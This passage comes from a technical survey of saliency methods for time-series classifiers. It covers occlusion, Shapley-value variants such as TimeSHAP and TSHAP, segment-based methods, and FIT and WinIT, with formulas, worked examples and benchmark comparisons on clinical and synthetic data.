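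A learned generator, like the one in FIT, predicts plausible values from other parts of the series. It has to be trained, and its errors affect the saliency scores. Even a perfect generator can hide the classifier's reliance on a time step, because it restores the removed evidence if the missing value can be predicted from neighbouring steps.

### One step or a whole window

The same redundancy affects simpler replacement rules. If a patient's temperature reads 38.0, 38.1 and 38.2 °C in successive hours, interpolating the middle value changes nothing, and carrying the previous value forward changes it by only 0.1 °C. Replacing it with zero makes the model react to an impossible drop in temperature. None of these replacements shows how much the model relies on the fever.

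A wider window also removes a step's neighbours. Suppose the largest-value detector from the first section reads 24 time steps, with a value of 5 at steps 10 to 15 and zeros elsewhere. Zeroing any one step has no effect because other steps still hold a 5, and even a five-step window leaves at least one 5 in place. A six-step window that covers the whole plateau lowers the alarm probability by 0.9997. If we don't know the plateau's length and use ten-step windows, five different positions cover it. Together they span steps 6 to 19, so 14 steps get a positive score although only six matter.

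The window therefore has to be at least as wide as the repeated evidence, but any extra width blurs the map. Widening it works poorly when the duplicates are far apart, because a window that covers both also removes everything between them.

### Shapley values

Shapley values handle separated duplicates by removing parts in many combinations. In the language of game theory, each part that receives a score is a player. Start from a baseline series in which every player has its replacement value, restore the players one at a time in some order, and record how much the output rises when each one returns. A player's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders:

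φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ F(x_(S∪{i})) − F(x_S) ].

Here n is the number of players, S is any set that excludes player i, and x_S is the series with only the players in S restored. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the players in S come before i. The scores add up to F(x) minus the output for the baseline.

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires running the model on all 2^n subsets of the n players. With 48 time steps as players, that is about 281 trillion runs, or nine years at a million runs a second. Shapley value sampling instead averages over M random orders of the players, which takes about M × n runs. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026) applies it to groups of related channels within segments of time. The estimate is noisy when players duplicate each other. Each of the largest-value detector's two spikes contributes almost everything in half of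 the orders and almost nothing in the rest, so the standard error is still about 0.05 after 100 orders.

KernelSHAP, introduced by Lundberg and Lee, runs the classifier on random subsets of the input features and fits a linear model that predicts the output from which features are present. It weights the subsets so that the linear model's coefficients approximate the Shapley values. LIME, an older method, also fits a linear model to altered copies of the input, but gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. Its time-series versions treat segments as the features. LEFTIST cuts the series into segments of equal length, while LIMESegment cuts it where it detects a change in the pattern.

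Shapley values also rely on unrealistic inputs, and taking more samples doesn't fix this. Single-step occlusion alters only one step, whereas the Shapley formula gives equal total weight to every subset size, so on average about half of the series is missing.

Computing Shapley values for a time series requires choosing which parts of it to treat as players. *timeXplain* (Mujkanovic, Doskoč et al., 2020) explored slices of time, ranges of frequency and summary statistics. Most later methods use groups of time steps.

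### TimeSHAP: grouping the distant past

*TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020) explains the predictions of a bank's fraud detector, a GRU that reads a customer's logins, transactions and changes to account settings. Earlier applications of SHAP to recurrent networks kept the hidden state fixed and altered only the latest event, so that event got all the credit. TimeSHAP alters the whole sequence, replacing removed events with each channel's average in the training data.

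To reduce the number of players, it merges old events into one:

1. Put every event except the latest into an "old" block and compute the exact Shapley values of the old and recent blocks. With two players, this takes only four subsets.
2. Move the newest event out of the old block and repeat, until the old block's value is smaller than a tolerance, 0.025 in the main experiments.
3. Treat the old block as one player and each remaining event as a player of its own.
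4. Run KernelSHAP with at most 32,000 subsets.

The number of search steps is proportional to the sequence length. Merging i of l events reduces the number of subsets from about 2^l to about 2^(l−i). In 1,000 sequences the model had flagged as fraud, merging reduced the median number of players from 138.5 to 14 and raised the share of sequences short enough for an exact calculation from 10 to 58 percent.

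The scores also varied less between runs, with their standard deviation over ten runs falling from 1.71 to 0.98 times their mean, but a typical score still varied by about its own size. Merging can also hide events that matter. If one old event raises the fraud score by 0.2 and another lowers it by 0.2, their block has a value near zero, so TimeSHAP merges them.

TimeSHAP can also score individual observations. It first finds the most important events and channels, then treats each observation of an important channel at an important event as a separate player and combines the rest into groups. For 60 events and 10 channels, with two events and three channels above the threshold, this leaves 13 players instead of 600.

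On average, the latest event accounted for 41 percent of the fraud score and earlier events for 59 percent. In one sequence of 286 events, the latest transaction contributed only 0.001, while the events one and four places earlier contributed 0.24 and 0.48. The pattern began with a change to the account settings, followed by a login and then transactions. Fraud analysts recognise this pattern as typical of a stolen account, which is evidence that the explanation is plausible. The customer's age also had a high score, which suggested possible discrimination, and a later audit found more false alarms among older customers.

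TimeSHAP did less well in a deletion test on other models. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) compares methods on five clinical models, where a higher score means a larger change in the prediction. TimeSHAP scored between 0.009 and 0.029, below integrated gradients on every model (0.031 to 0.067). This may be partly because TimeSHAP merges old events and so doesn't rank them against each other.

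For models that predict at every time step, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Irregular Temporal Classification of Multidrug Resistance Acquisition* (2024) repeats the TimeSHAP calculation for each prediction, using only the steps up to that point.

### WindowSHAP and TSHAP: grouping neighbours

WindowSHAP groups neighbouring time steps throughout the series instead of merging only the distant past. Le Nguyen and Ifrim describe three versions. The stationary version cuts the series into equal windows, the sliding version moves a single window along the series, and the dynamic version keeps splitting the series until it meets a stopping condition. All three then use KernelSHAP. Ten equal windows have only 1,024 subsets, however long the series is.

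TSHAP, their own method, makes the calculation exact by giving each window a separate game with two players, the steps inside the window W and the steps outside it:

φ(W) = ½ · [ F(x) − F(x without W) ] + ½ · [ F(only W) − F(x̄) ],

where x̄ is the baseline series, which they call the background. The first bracket is ordinary occlusion, and the second is the effect of adding the window to an otherwise empty series. TSHAP divides each window's value by the window's length, and a time step's score is the average over all windows that contain it. For a series of 200 steps, with windows of 20 steps starting at every fifth step, this takes 76 model runs per background series.

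With a one-step window and a zero background, the formula gives each of the detector's two spikes about 0.5, which matches its ordinary Shapley value. With three equal spikes, each still gets about 0.5, because removing one has no effect and adding one to an empty series has the full effect, but its ordinary Shapley value is one third. TSHAP's values are exact for each two-player game, but the windows' values need not add up to the total change in output.

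Le Nguyen and Ifrim also propose that, in a two-class problem, the model's predicted probability for the background should be close to 0.5, so that the scores explain why the model chose a class instead of remaining undecided. They tested this on artificial series containing two bursts of sine waves. A hand-written classifier counted the cycles in each burst and predicted the positive class if the two frequencies added up to more than 60. They compared TSHAP's scores with the correct ones using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two maps are proportional.

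| Background | Probability of its predicted class | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 1.00 | −0.17 |
| Average of the training series | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| All training series in turn | 0.62 | 0.91 |
| Series at the class boundary | 0.54 | 0.91 |

The result supports the principle, but the test is biased towards it, because the "correct" score of each burst is defined as its frequency minus half the threshold, which already takes the class boundary as the reference. The training average also did fairly well even though its predicted probability was 0.99, so distance from 0.5 is not the only factor.

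They then compared several methods on the same task, using all training series as the background. They also ran a removal test on five real datasets with MiniROCKET, a faster variant of ROCKET. The last column shows how much the predicted probability moved in the expected direction after removal.

| Method | Cosine similarity | Seconds for 30 series | Removal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSHAP | 0.906 | 6.0 | 0.213 |
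| WindowSHAP, sliding | 0.909 | 9.3 | 0.194 |
| WindowSHAP, stationary | 0.802 | 534 | 0.153 |
| WindowSHAP, dynamic | 0.534 | 56 | 0.176 |
| Shapley sampling, ten segments | 0.801 | 7.9 | 0.091 |
| Ablation, ten segments | 0.810 | 0.4 | 0.123 |
| LEFTIST | 0.623 | 0.1 | 0.110 |
| LIMESegment | 0.267 | 488 | 0.196 |
| Random scores | 0.003 | 0.0 | 0.027 |

TSHAP is accurate and fast, but sliding WindowSHAP comes close on every measure. On the artificial data, removing ten segments one at a time did as well as computing Shapley values for ten segments, with a small fraction of the computation. The scores from the removal test deserve less weight, because the test replaced the highest-scoring values with zeros, and the same paper shows that zeros are often informative to classifiers. On the Wine dataset, random scores reached 0.154 and TSHAP only 0.059.

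Sliding windows spread scores to neighbouring steps, as in the plateau example. On the artificial data, 97.5 percent of relevant steps received a score with the right sign (recall), but only 49 percent of scored steps were relevant (precision). A second version of TSHAP joins adjacent high-scoring windows into one region and scores the region as a whole. This raised precision to 95 percent and lowered recall to 78 percent.

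Grouping across channels also loses information. In *TempShap* (2026), a forecasting target depends on one channel 8 to 10 steps back and on another 16 to 18 steps back. Methods that score individual observations recovered both dependencies, but methods that score whole channels or whole stretches of time could not separate them.

### Does it matter where the cuts fall?

In *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification*, Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues (2025) compared eight segmentation methods on five datasets and four classifiers. They conclude that the number of segments matters more than the method, and that segments of equal length usually do as well as or better than the alternatives. Equal segments can still split a heartbeat in two or combine it with an unrelated stretch.

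The main exception was a dataset of stars' brightness over time, classified by a residual network, where three of the methods produced segments of very uneven length. These methods did worse than the others when the test replaced values with noise and better when it replaced them with an average, so the ranking of the segmentations depended on the replacement values. Uneven segments also need a correction for length. If a segment of 100 steps and one of 5 steps both have a Shapley value of 0.2, copying 0.2 to every step gives the long segment 20 times as much in total. Dividing by length instead gives each step 0.002 in the long segment and 0.04 in the short one, and in most cases this improved the maps' test scores.

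All of these methods cut the series according to its length or its statistics. Implet, ShapeX and CoLaX instead look for subsequences that are meaningful for the classification.

### Implet: segments from an existing map

Implet starts from a saliency map that another method has already produced and extracts the stretches with high scores. It scans the series for a step whose standardised score is at least 1, then chooses the end point that maximises

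Σ |score| + 0.1 · length.

A segment must have at least three steps and at most half the length of the series. Taken literally, the formula would make every segment grow to the maximum length, because each extra step raises the total. The reported segments are much shorter (typically 3 of 24 steps on one dataset), so the software presumably counts below-average scores as negative. Meng and colleagues also cluster segments with similar shapes and scores to summarise many predictions at once. On recordings of people drawing a gun or pointing a finger, they found one cluster of rising movements and one of falling movements for each class.

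The Implet paper tested its segments on 13 two-class datasets by replacing each with a random smooth curve and comparing the loss of accuracy with the loss from replacing a random segment of the same length. Replacing Implet's segments almost always caused the larger loss. Segments from plain gradients, gradient times input and DeepLIFT worked well, while LIME and KernelSHAP gave scattered scores that rarely formed usable segments. For comparison, the paper also removed shapelets, which are short patterns that distinguish the classes in the training data. This often reduced accuracy no more than removing random segments did, because a pattern can separate the classes in the data without being the one the model uses.

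The losses were smaller for InceptionTime, a deeper convolutional network, possibly because it could infer the class from what remained. Implet also did poorly on a dataset of earthquake records, where several events together determine the class, and on one of engine noise, where the evidence is a repeated frequency. Removing all of a series' segments at once helped with the earthquake records. Implet depends entirely on the original map, so it cannot recover evidence that the map missed.

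### ShapeX and CoLaX: learned segments

*ShapeX* chooses the players using shapelets it learns itself. These are a small set of short filters trained to predict the class, match real stretches of the series and differ from one another. In a new series, the segments where each filter responds strongly become the players. *ShapeX* replaces removed segments with straight lines and computes Shapley values from the outputs of the classifier under study. It considers only combinations of connected segments, so the computation per segment grows in proportion to the number of segments instead of factorially.

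In tests on transformers across 112 standard datasets, when the lowest-ranked steps were removed first, ShapeX's rankings preserved the models' performance best on average. On two datasets, replacing ShapeX's learned segments with segments of equal length made its maps worse, in contrast to what Papadeas and colleagues found for segmentation methods that don't learn from class labels.

*CoLaX* accounts for the fact that the same local pattern can mean different things in different series. A jump in heart rate, for example, is normal during exercise but may be alarming at rest. CoLaX learns a summary of the whole series and uses it to strengthen or weaken each pattern's response before deciding which regions become players. It again computes Shapley values from the classifier's outputs. On four artificial datasets, its AUPRC was on average 30 percent higher than that of the next-best method.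 On electrocardiograms, its AUPRC was only slightly higher than ShapeX's (0.741 against 0.723), and ShapeX had the better AUP and AUR.

The main objection to both methods is that the segmentation can determine the result independently of the classifier. Their filters learn from the class labels, not from the classifier's behaviour. In CoLaX, time steps outside every candidate segment always keep their original values and score zero. If a classifier relied on a recording artefact that the filters had not picked up, the saliency map would not show it.

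The papers' own experiments support this concern. ShapeX includes a variant that skips the Shapley values and uses the filters' responses directly as the map, without using the classifier. On electrocardiograms, its AUPRC was 0.698, compared with 0.723 for the full method. AUR fell much further, from 0.696 to 0.385, so the Shapley step helped to cover whole segments. Taking the shapelets from another learning method, while still computing Shapley values from the classifier, reduced AUPRC to 0.472. For CoLaX, removing the whole-series summary lowered AUPRC on one artificial dataset from 0.933 to 0.290, with the same classifier and Shapley formula.

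These figures measure agreement with planted patterns or annotated heartbeats. A segmentation method trained on the same labels can find these without revealing much about a particular classifier. A user can check for this by also occluding equal windows across the whole series, including the parts outside the learned segments.

### Importance over a whole dataset

Removal can also identify the time steps a model relies on across many series. *Feature Importance Explanations for Temporal Black-Box Models* (Sood and Craven, 2021) replaces a window of one channel with the same window from another series and measures how much the model's error rises on average. Unlike occlusion for a single prediction, this method uses the true labels, so a channel counts as important only if it helps the model predict correctly.

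The TIME method first shuffles a whole channel among the series. If this raises the error significantly, a binary search from each end finds the stretches that can be shuffled with little effect, and the rest is the important window. TIME then shuffles the values within that window to test whether their order matters. Because this involves many statistical tests, TIME also limits the expected share of false discoveries, to 10 percent in the experiments.

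On 100 artificial datasets with 10 channels and 20 time steps, TIME found 92 percent of the relevant observations, and 5 percent of the observations it reported were irrelevant. Shuffling observations one at a time found 82 percent of the relevant observations, and 18 percent of those it reported were irrelevant. The data suited TIME because each relevant channel had exactly one important window, as the method assumes.

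Sood and Craven also applied TIME to an LSTM that predicts deaths in MIMIC-III from the first 48 hours of intensive care. TIME identified 31 of 76 channels as important, almost always in a window towards the end of the stay. Fading gradients cannot explain why the windows fall so late, because TIME does not use gradients. A new LSTM trained on only these channels and windows reached an AUROC of 0.836, compared with 0.838 for the original and an average of 0.801 for models given 31 random channels and windows. The selected observations are therefore enough to predict almost as well, although the original model may still use others. Because the windows are the same for every patient, they cannot show which hours raised a particular patient's predicted risk.

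## Scoring by the shift in prediction: FIT and WinIT

Clinicians who monitor a patient's predicted risk often care more about its changes than its level. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *Delta-XAI*, give the example of two patients, each with an estimated 50 percent probability of sepsis. One is improving, down from 90 percent, while the other is up from 10 percent and may be deteriorating quickly. A saliency map that explains only the current level doesn't show this difference. Tonekaboni and colleagues designed Feature Importance in Time (FIT) to explain the change. It applies to models that predict at every time step and scores each new observation by how much of the latest shift in the prediction it can account for.

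### The FIT score

Let X_0:t be all observations up to step t, S a subset of the channels, and x_S,t the new values of those channels. The score is

I(S,t) = KL( p(y|X_0:t) ‖ p(y|X_0:t−1) ) − KL( p(y|X_0:t) ‖ p(y|X_0:t−1, x_S,t) ).

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ_y P(y) · ln[ P(y) / Q(y) ].

The KL divergence is zero when P and Q are identical and large when an outcome that is likely under P has a low probability under Q. In the example from the first section, a patient's risk of death rises from 0.1 to 0.6 at hour 30. The divergence is 0.6 · ln(0.6/0.1) + 0.4 · ln(0.4/0.9), or about 0.75.

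This 0.75 is the first term of the score, the total shift since the previous hour. The second term is the shift left unexplained when the model receives all the earlier hours but only the channels in S at hour 30. The table shows some possible cases.

| Only new observation available | Predicted risk | Unexplained shift | FIT score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.73 |
| Temperature | 0.1 | 0.75 | 0 |
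| Oxygen saturation | 0.05 | 1.14 | −0.39 |
| Lactate | 0.99 | 1.18 | −0.42 |

A positive score means the observation moves the prediction closer to its new value, and the maximum, 0.75, means it moves the prediction all the way there. A score of zero means the observation explains none of the shift. A negative score means that with this observation alone, the prediction would be further from its new value than it was an hour earlier.

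An observation can score below zero because it pushes the prediction against the overall change or because it pushes too far in the same direction. In the table, oxygen saturation scores −0.39 because it lowers the risk while the overall risk rises. Lactate raises the risk past its final value, and the other readings bring it back down to 0.6. Lactate therefore has the lowest score of the four, below a temperature reading with no effect. If new readings cancel out and the risk stays the same, the first term is zero and no observation can score above zero, even if one pushed the risk up sharply and another pulled it down.

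The sign of a FIT score also doesn't show whether the risk went up or down. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2025) criticise FIT for this in *DeltaSHAP*, because clinicians need to know whether a reading points to deterioration or recovery. Scores from different hours are also hard to compare because the divergence is not symmetric. A fall from 0.6 to 0.1, for example, has a maximum score of only 0.55.

Occlusion removes one observation and keeps the others, while FIT keeps one new observation and removes the other new ones. Suppose either of two abnormal readings is enough to raise the risk from 0.1 to 0.6. Removing one has no effect, so occlusion gives both a score of zero, while FIT gives each the full 0.75. If the rise requires both readings, occlusion gives each a score of 0.5 and FIT gives each zero.

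FIT can deal with the second case by scoring the two channels together as one subset. Tonekaboni and colleagues note, for example, that heart rate and blood pressure changing independently of each other can indicate instability. But someone has to choose which subsets to score, since 28 channels have about 268 million of them. In the paper's one test of subsets on hospital data, deleting groups of related channels lowered the AUROC by 0.004 to 0.011, and the largest drop had an uncertainty of 0.015.

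### Filling in the missing channels

The second term requires a prediction from incomplete data, but most models need a value for every channel. FIT therefore trains a generator, a second network that predicts plausible values for the next time step from the history. The generator learns from the series alone and needs no class labels. The score for one subset at one time step is then computed as follows:

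1. Run the model on the data up to t−1 and up to t, and compute the divergence between the two predictions.
2. Give the history up to t−1 to the generator, which returns a joint distribution for all channels at step t.
3. Condition this distribution on the observed values x_S,t and draw values for the remaining channels.
4. Run the model on the history, the real x_S,t and the drawn values.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 L times, average the predictions, and subtract their divergence from the one in step 1.

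This averaging over random draws is called Monte Carlo estimation. With 10 draws for each pair of hour and channel, 48 hours and 28 channels take about 13,400 model runs per patient.

The generator is a recurrent network that outputs a multivariate normal distribution with a full covariance matrix, so it can represent correlations between channels. Suppose it predicts a heart rate of 80 with a standard deviation of 5 and a systolic blood pressure of 120 with a standard deviation of 10, with a correlation of −0.6 between them. If the observed heart rate is 100, four standard deviations above its mean, the conditional distribution for blood pressure has a mean of 96 and a standard deviation of 8. Blood pressure values drawn from this distribution are consistent with the fast heart rate, whereas independent draws would often pair it with normal blood pressure.

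Realistic draws can give a high FIT score to a channel the classifier ignores. If the classifier uses only blood pressure, for example, heart rate can still score high because the generator can use it to fill in a low blood pressure. The score then partly reflects the relationship between the channels in the data, not only the classifier's use of them.

Tonekaboni and colleagues illustrate the score with a toy case in which two independent channels determine the outcome y = 2x_1 + 0x_2 plus noise. The first channel changes from 0 to 1, which shifts the predicted distribution by some amount C. Observing x_1 alone explains the whole shift, so its score is C − 0 = C, while observing x_2 alone explains none of it, so its score is C − C = 0. If the noise is normal with a variance of 1, the predicted mean moves from 0 to 2 and C is 2.

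In the toy case, past values don't help to predict new ones. In real series they do, and irrelevant channels can then receive credit because the first term uses the model's actual output at t−1, while the second uses predictions based on generated values for step t. Suppose a patient's blood pressure has been falling for hours and the generator predicts that it will keep falling. With generated values for every important channel, the predicted risk at hour 30 might be 0.4 instead of 0.1. A channel that the model ignores would then leave only 0.08 of the shift unexplained and score 0.67, almost as much as heart rate in the table. Tonekaboni and colleagues acknowledge that gradual shifts such as trends call for a generator that covers several time steps.

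### Tests on artificial data

Tonekaboni and colleagues built three artificial datasets, each with three channels, and later papers have reused them widely.

In the Spike data, each series has three channels of autocorrelated noise over 80 time steps, with linear trends added to two of the channels. Each channel has a 50% chance of being eligible for spikes, and an eligible channel receives two on average, at random times. The label changes from 0 to 1 at the first spike in the first channel and stays at 1. Only that spike counts as important, so a correct saliency map highlights one observation out of 240.

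The State data come from a hidden process that switches between two states. Each state has its own average value for every channel, and the current state determines which channel sets the probability of a positive label. The Switch-Feature data have three states, and each state continues to the next step with a probability of 0.95. The values follow smooth random curves (a Gaussian process), so a good generator has to learn how they change over time. In both datasets, the correct answer is the channel that sets the label probability, at the time step when the state changes.

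The table gives AUPRC values from Tonekaboni and colleagues.

| Method | Spike | State | Switch-Feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIT | 0.866 | 0.171 | 0.159 |
| Augmented feature occlusion | 0.932 | 0.025 | 0.048 |
| Feature occlusion | 0.894 | 0.023 | 0.031 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.671 | 0.041 | 0.045 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.520 | 0.038 | 0.043 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.516 | 0.024 | 0.036 |

On the Spike data, FIT did worse than both kinds of occlusion, which need no generator. It had the best AUROC for locating the spike (0.968, against 0.942 for augmented occlusion), but AUROC is a weak measure when only one of 240 observations is correct. Leung, Rooke and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction*, calculate that ranking the true observation fourth still gives an AUROC of 0.987, but an AUPRC of only 0.125. Gradient methods lost precision because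 they highlighted every spike in the first channel, although only the first spike changes the label.

FIT's relative lead on the other two datasets is large, but with an AUPRC of 0.171, most of the observations it ranks highly are still wrong. The other methods were close to chance on the State data, with AUROC values between 0.48 and 0.57. Gradient and attention methods often found the right channel but highlighted it for as long as the state lasted. This lowered their scores because the ground truth includes only the moment of change, which is also what FIT measures. Other researchers dispute that choice of ground truth.

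A deletion test on the State data does not depend on this definition. Replacing the observations that FIT ranked highest with their previous values lowered the classifier's AUROC by 0.71, compared with 0.50 for augmented occlusion. A drop of 0.71 would take even a perfect classifier to 0.29, well below the chance level of 0.5. The replacements therefore pushed the classifier toward wrong predictions as well as removing information, probably because a value carried forward from before a state change is evidence for the wrong state.

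### Tests on hospital records

FIT's results on MIMIC-III differ between mortality prediction and intervention prediction. The mortality model is the GRU described in the first section. The intervention model, a two-layer LSTM, predicts every hour whether a patient is receiving invasive ventilation, non-invasive ventilation, drugs that raise blood pressure, or another intervention. The table shows how far the AUROC fell when each patient's 50 highest-ranked observations were deleted.

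| Method | Mortality | Intervention |
|---|---|---|
| FIT | 0.133 | 0.050 |
| Feature occlusion | 0.095 | 0.058 |
| LIME | 0.087 | 0.064 |
| Augmented feature occlusion | 0.068 | 0.025 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.067 | 0.066 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.065 | 0.072 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.056 | 0.068 |

FIT ranked first on the mortality task, although its margin over feature occlusion is within the reported uncertainties of 0.025 and 0.042. On the intervention task, only augmented occlusion did worse than FIT. In a second mortality test, which removed the highest-scoring observations across all patients together, FIT and DeepLIFT were nearly equal, at 0.046 and 0.045.

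The choice of patients may also have helped FIT. For the 50-observation mortality test, Tonekaboni and colleagues selected patients whose predicted risk changed by more than 0.85 during the 48 hours. They wanted the deleted observations to have substantial scores, but these patients also have the largest shifts in predicted risk, which FIT uses to score observations. The result is less informative about patients whose risk started high and stayed high.

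### Explaining a change is not the same as explaining a prediction

FIT identifies the observations that explain the latest change in the prediction, so it can miss earlier observations that the current prediction still depends on. In the toy case, if x_1 stays at 1 for another step, the prediction still depends entirely on x_1, but x_1 scores zero because the prediction has not changed.

The largest-value detector shows the same distinction over time. If it reports a probability after every step of the series (0, 5, 0, 0, 4, 0), the probability jumps at step 2 and then stays the same. FIT gives step 2 a score of 8.0 and every other step zero, which correctly identifies when the alarm switched on. But an engineer couldn't tell from these scores that step 5 would keep the alarm on if the first spike were an error.

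A high FIT score at hour 12 therefore means that a reading changed the predicted risk at hour 12. It doesn't show whether the reading still matters at hour 48, because later readings may have reversed its effect. If a classifier gives only one label at the end, FIT has no sequence of predictions to compare. One could run such a classifier on shortened series, but it may not have been trained on incomplete series.

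FIT explains only part of a change in prediction. Kim and colleagues show in *Delta-XAI* that when a model reads a fixed number of recent steps, its prediction can change for three reasons: new observations enter the window, the oldest ones leave it, and those in between can have a different effect than before. FIT scores only the new observations. Suppose a model reacts to an abnormal laboratory result two hours late. The result scores near zero when it arrives, because the predicted risk has not changed yet. When the risk jumps two hours later, any single new observation is enough to reproduce the jump, because the laboratory result is already in the model's history. FIT therefore gives high scores to all the channels at that hour, including irrelevant ones.

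### WinIT: following an observation into later predictions

Leung and colleagues designed Windowed Feature Importance in Time (WinIT) to account for delayed effects. It scores an observation by how much it influences the predictions at its own time step and at several later ones.

Because a channel's later values often repeat the information from step a, WinIT removes a whole stretch. Let i(a,b) be the total change in the class probabilities at step b when generated values replace the channel's values from step a to step b. The importance of step a for the prediction at b is

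I(a,b) = i(a,b) − i(a+1,b),

and when a and b are the same step it is simply i(b,b). The final score for step a is the average of I(a,b) over b = a, a+1, …, a+N−1, where N is the window size. Near the end of the series, the average covers only the steps that remain.

Leung and colleagues explain the subtraction with a toy case in which a signal changes the prediction at a later step. Suppose a spike at step 10 makes the probability of a positive label jump from 0.01 to 0.99 at step 12. The table gives the effects on that probability, assuming the generator fills the gaps with ordinary values.

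| Step a | Effect of removing a to 12 | Effect of removing a+1 to 12 | Importance of step a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.98 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 0 | none removed | 0 |

Both stretches include the spike before step 10, so their effects cancel, and neither includes it after step 10. The extra observation therefore makes a difference only at step 10.

For each prediction, the importances across the window add up to the effect of removing the channel from the whole window. WinIT in effect restores the time steps in chronological order and credits each one with the resulting change. Shapley values average over all orders, so the two methods can disagree about duplicated evidence. For the detector, with zeros as the generated values and a window of at least five steps, WinIT gives step 2 an importance of 0.9997 for the final alarm and step 5 an importance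 of 0. Ordinary occlusion gave step 2 only 0.0003. WinIT therefore prevents later duplicates from hiding an earlier spike, but it always assigns the credit to the earliest one.

Leung and colleagues tested WinIT on new versions of the Spike and State data and on Delayed Spike data, in which the label changes two steps after the spike. They trained a GRU for each dataset and used a window of 10. The table gives AUPRC values.

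| Method | Spike | Delayed Spike | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinIT | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.260 |
| FIT | 0.803 | 0.002 | 0.230 |
| Augmented feature occlusion | 0.944 | 0.005 | 0.027 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.887 | 0.883 | 0.022 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.378 | 0.421 | 0.022 |
| Dynamask | 0.503 | 0.502 | 0.278 |

A delay of two steps made FIT fail. On average, it ranked the true spike 168th out of 240 observations, lower than a random ranking would. Augmented occlusion also failed, probably because it too measured only each observation's effect on the prediction at the same step. DeepLIFT was almost unaffected, so a method can handle the delayed data without a generator or a window.

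On the State data, WinIT improved only slightly on FIT. Dynamask, a learned mask described in the next section, appears to perform best, but many of its scores are tied. Calculating the area under the curve differently lowers its AUPRC from 0.278 to 0.038 but leaves WinIT's at 0.260.

The Spike results also differ considerably from those Tonekaboni and colleagues reported for the same design. DeepLIFT rose from 0.520 to 0.887, while integrated gradients fell from 0.671 to 0.378. Feature occlusion fell from 0.894 to 0.187, with a standard deviation of 0.332 across five training runs. A gap of a few hundredths between two methods on these data therefore means little unless it holds across several trained models.

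### What the generator and the window cost

Computing the scores is slow even after the generator is trained. For 200 patients, FIT took 353 seconds, compared with 126 for integrated gradients and 5 for DeepLIFT, although FIT was faster than integrated gradients on the artificial data. WinIT's run time grows in proportion to the window size. With 48 hours, 28 channels, a window of 10 and the three random draws that Leung and colleagues use, a complete map takes about 36,500 model runs. Each channel's scores are computed independently, so the channels can be processed in parallel.

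The window has to be at least as long as the delay, which the user usually doesn't know. On the Delayed Spike data, WinIT's accuracy improved sharply as the window grew to three steps, the minimum that covers a two-step delay, and then levelled off. But averaging over a long window dilutes brief effects. If a reading at hour 20 changes only that hour's prediction by 0.2, its score with a window of 10 is 0.02. The same reading at hour 48 scores 0.2, because no later predictions remain to average over. Leung and colleagues name the choice of window as a limitation and hope to automate it.

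When Tonekaboni and colleagues replaced FIT's generator with simpler rules, either carrying the previous value forward or using an average, its AUPRC fell from 0.15 to 0.03. WinIT's generator is simpler than FIT's in that it predicts a channel from the past alone, without using the other channels' current values. It may therefore fill in a normal heart rate just as blood pressure collapses.

Even with a good generator, WinIT can credit a time step that the classifier didn't use. Suppose a classifier uses only the latest value of a channel, and the channel jumps at step 10 and then stays high. A good generator that has the value at step 10 will predict high values from then on, so removing steps 11 to 15 barely changes the prediction at step 15. Removing step 10 as well changes it a lot. WinIT therefore gives almost all the credit for that prediction to step 10, when the information first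 appeared in the data, although the classifier used only the value at step 15.

*DeltaSHAP* computes Shapley values for the latest observations only, and it fills in missing ones with a simple rule, such as carrying the previous value forward, instead of a generator. This makes it faster. Its scores add up to the difference between the predictions with and without the latest observations, and they are signed, so they show the direction of each effect, which FIT's scores do not. But it gives no score to earlier observations, so like FIT, it has difficulty with delayed effects. *Delta-XAI* instead applies existing methods to the difference between two predictions, so they can assign credit to any observation in either window.

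Researchers have only begun to test the generators separately from the saliency scores. *GRAIL* (Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses a generator to replace whole regions of a series, such as the waves of a heartbeat. The generator's uncertainty estimates were poor even where the method did best in faithfulness tests. A good result in a deletion test therefore doesn't guarantee that the generated values are realistic, and users of FIT or WinIT should compare those values with held-out data.

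*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) reports a small test on three forecasting models with two input steps. One model uses the earlier step directly, and the correct score for that step in the other two is zero. FIT and WinIT scored the earlier step 0.00 in all three models, so they missed the one real dependence but avoided the false credit that integrated gradients gave in one case. The paper recommends better conditional sampling, although FIT may have missed the dependence because it does not measure delayed effects.

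## Learned masks: searching for the smallest part of the series that preserves the prediction

FIT and WinIT score one channel at a time, so they can miss observations that matter only in combination, and a long series has too many combinations to test one by one. Learned-mask methods use gradient descent to search for a good combination. The mask is a table of T × D scores between 0 and 1, one per observation, and the final scores are the saliency map. An observation with a score of 1 keeps its true value, one with a score of 0 gets a replacement value, and scores in between give a mixture of the two. The method runs the classifier on the altered series and adjusts all the scores together, so that the prediction stays close to the original while the mask keeps as little of the series as possible.

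### Dynamask

Crabbé and van der Schaar adapted this idea from image classification in a method called Dynamask. They build each replacement value from the same channel at neighbouring times. In the moving-average version, the altered value is

x̃_(t,d) = m_(t,d) · x_(t,d) + (1 − m_(t,d)) · μ_(t,d),

where m is the score and μ is the channel's average from W steps before t to W steps after it. A past-only version averages step t and the W steps before it, for settings where later values are unknown. The Gaussian blur takes a weighted average of the whole channel, with weight exp(−(t − s)²/2σ²) for step s. The width σ is σ_max · (1 − m), so a score of 1 leaves the value alone and lower scores blur it more.

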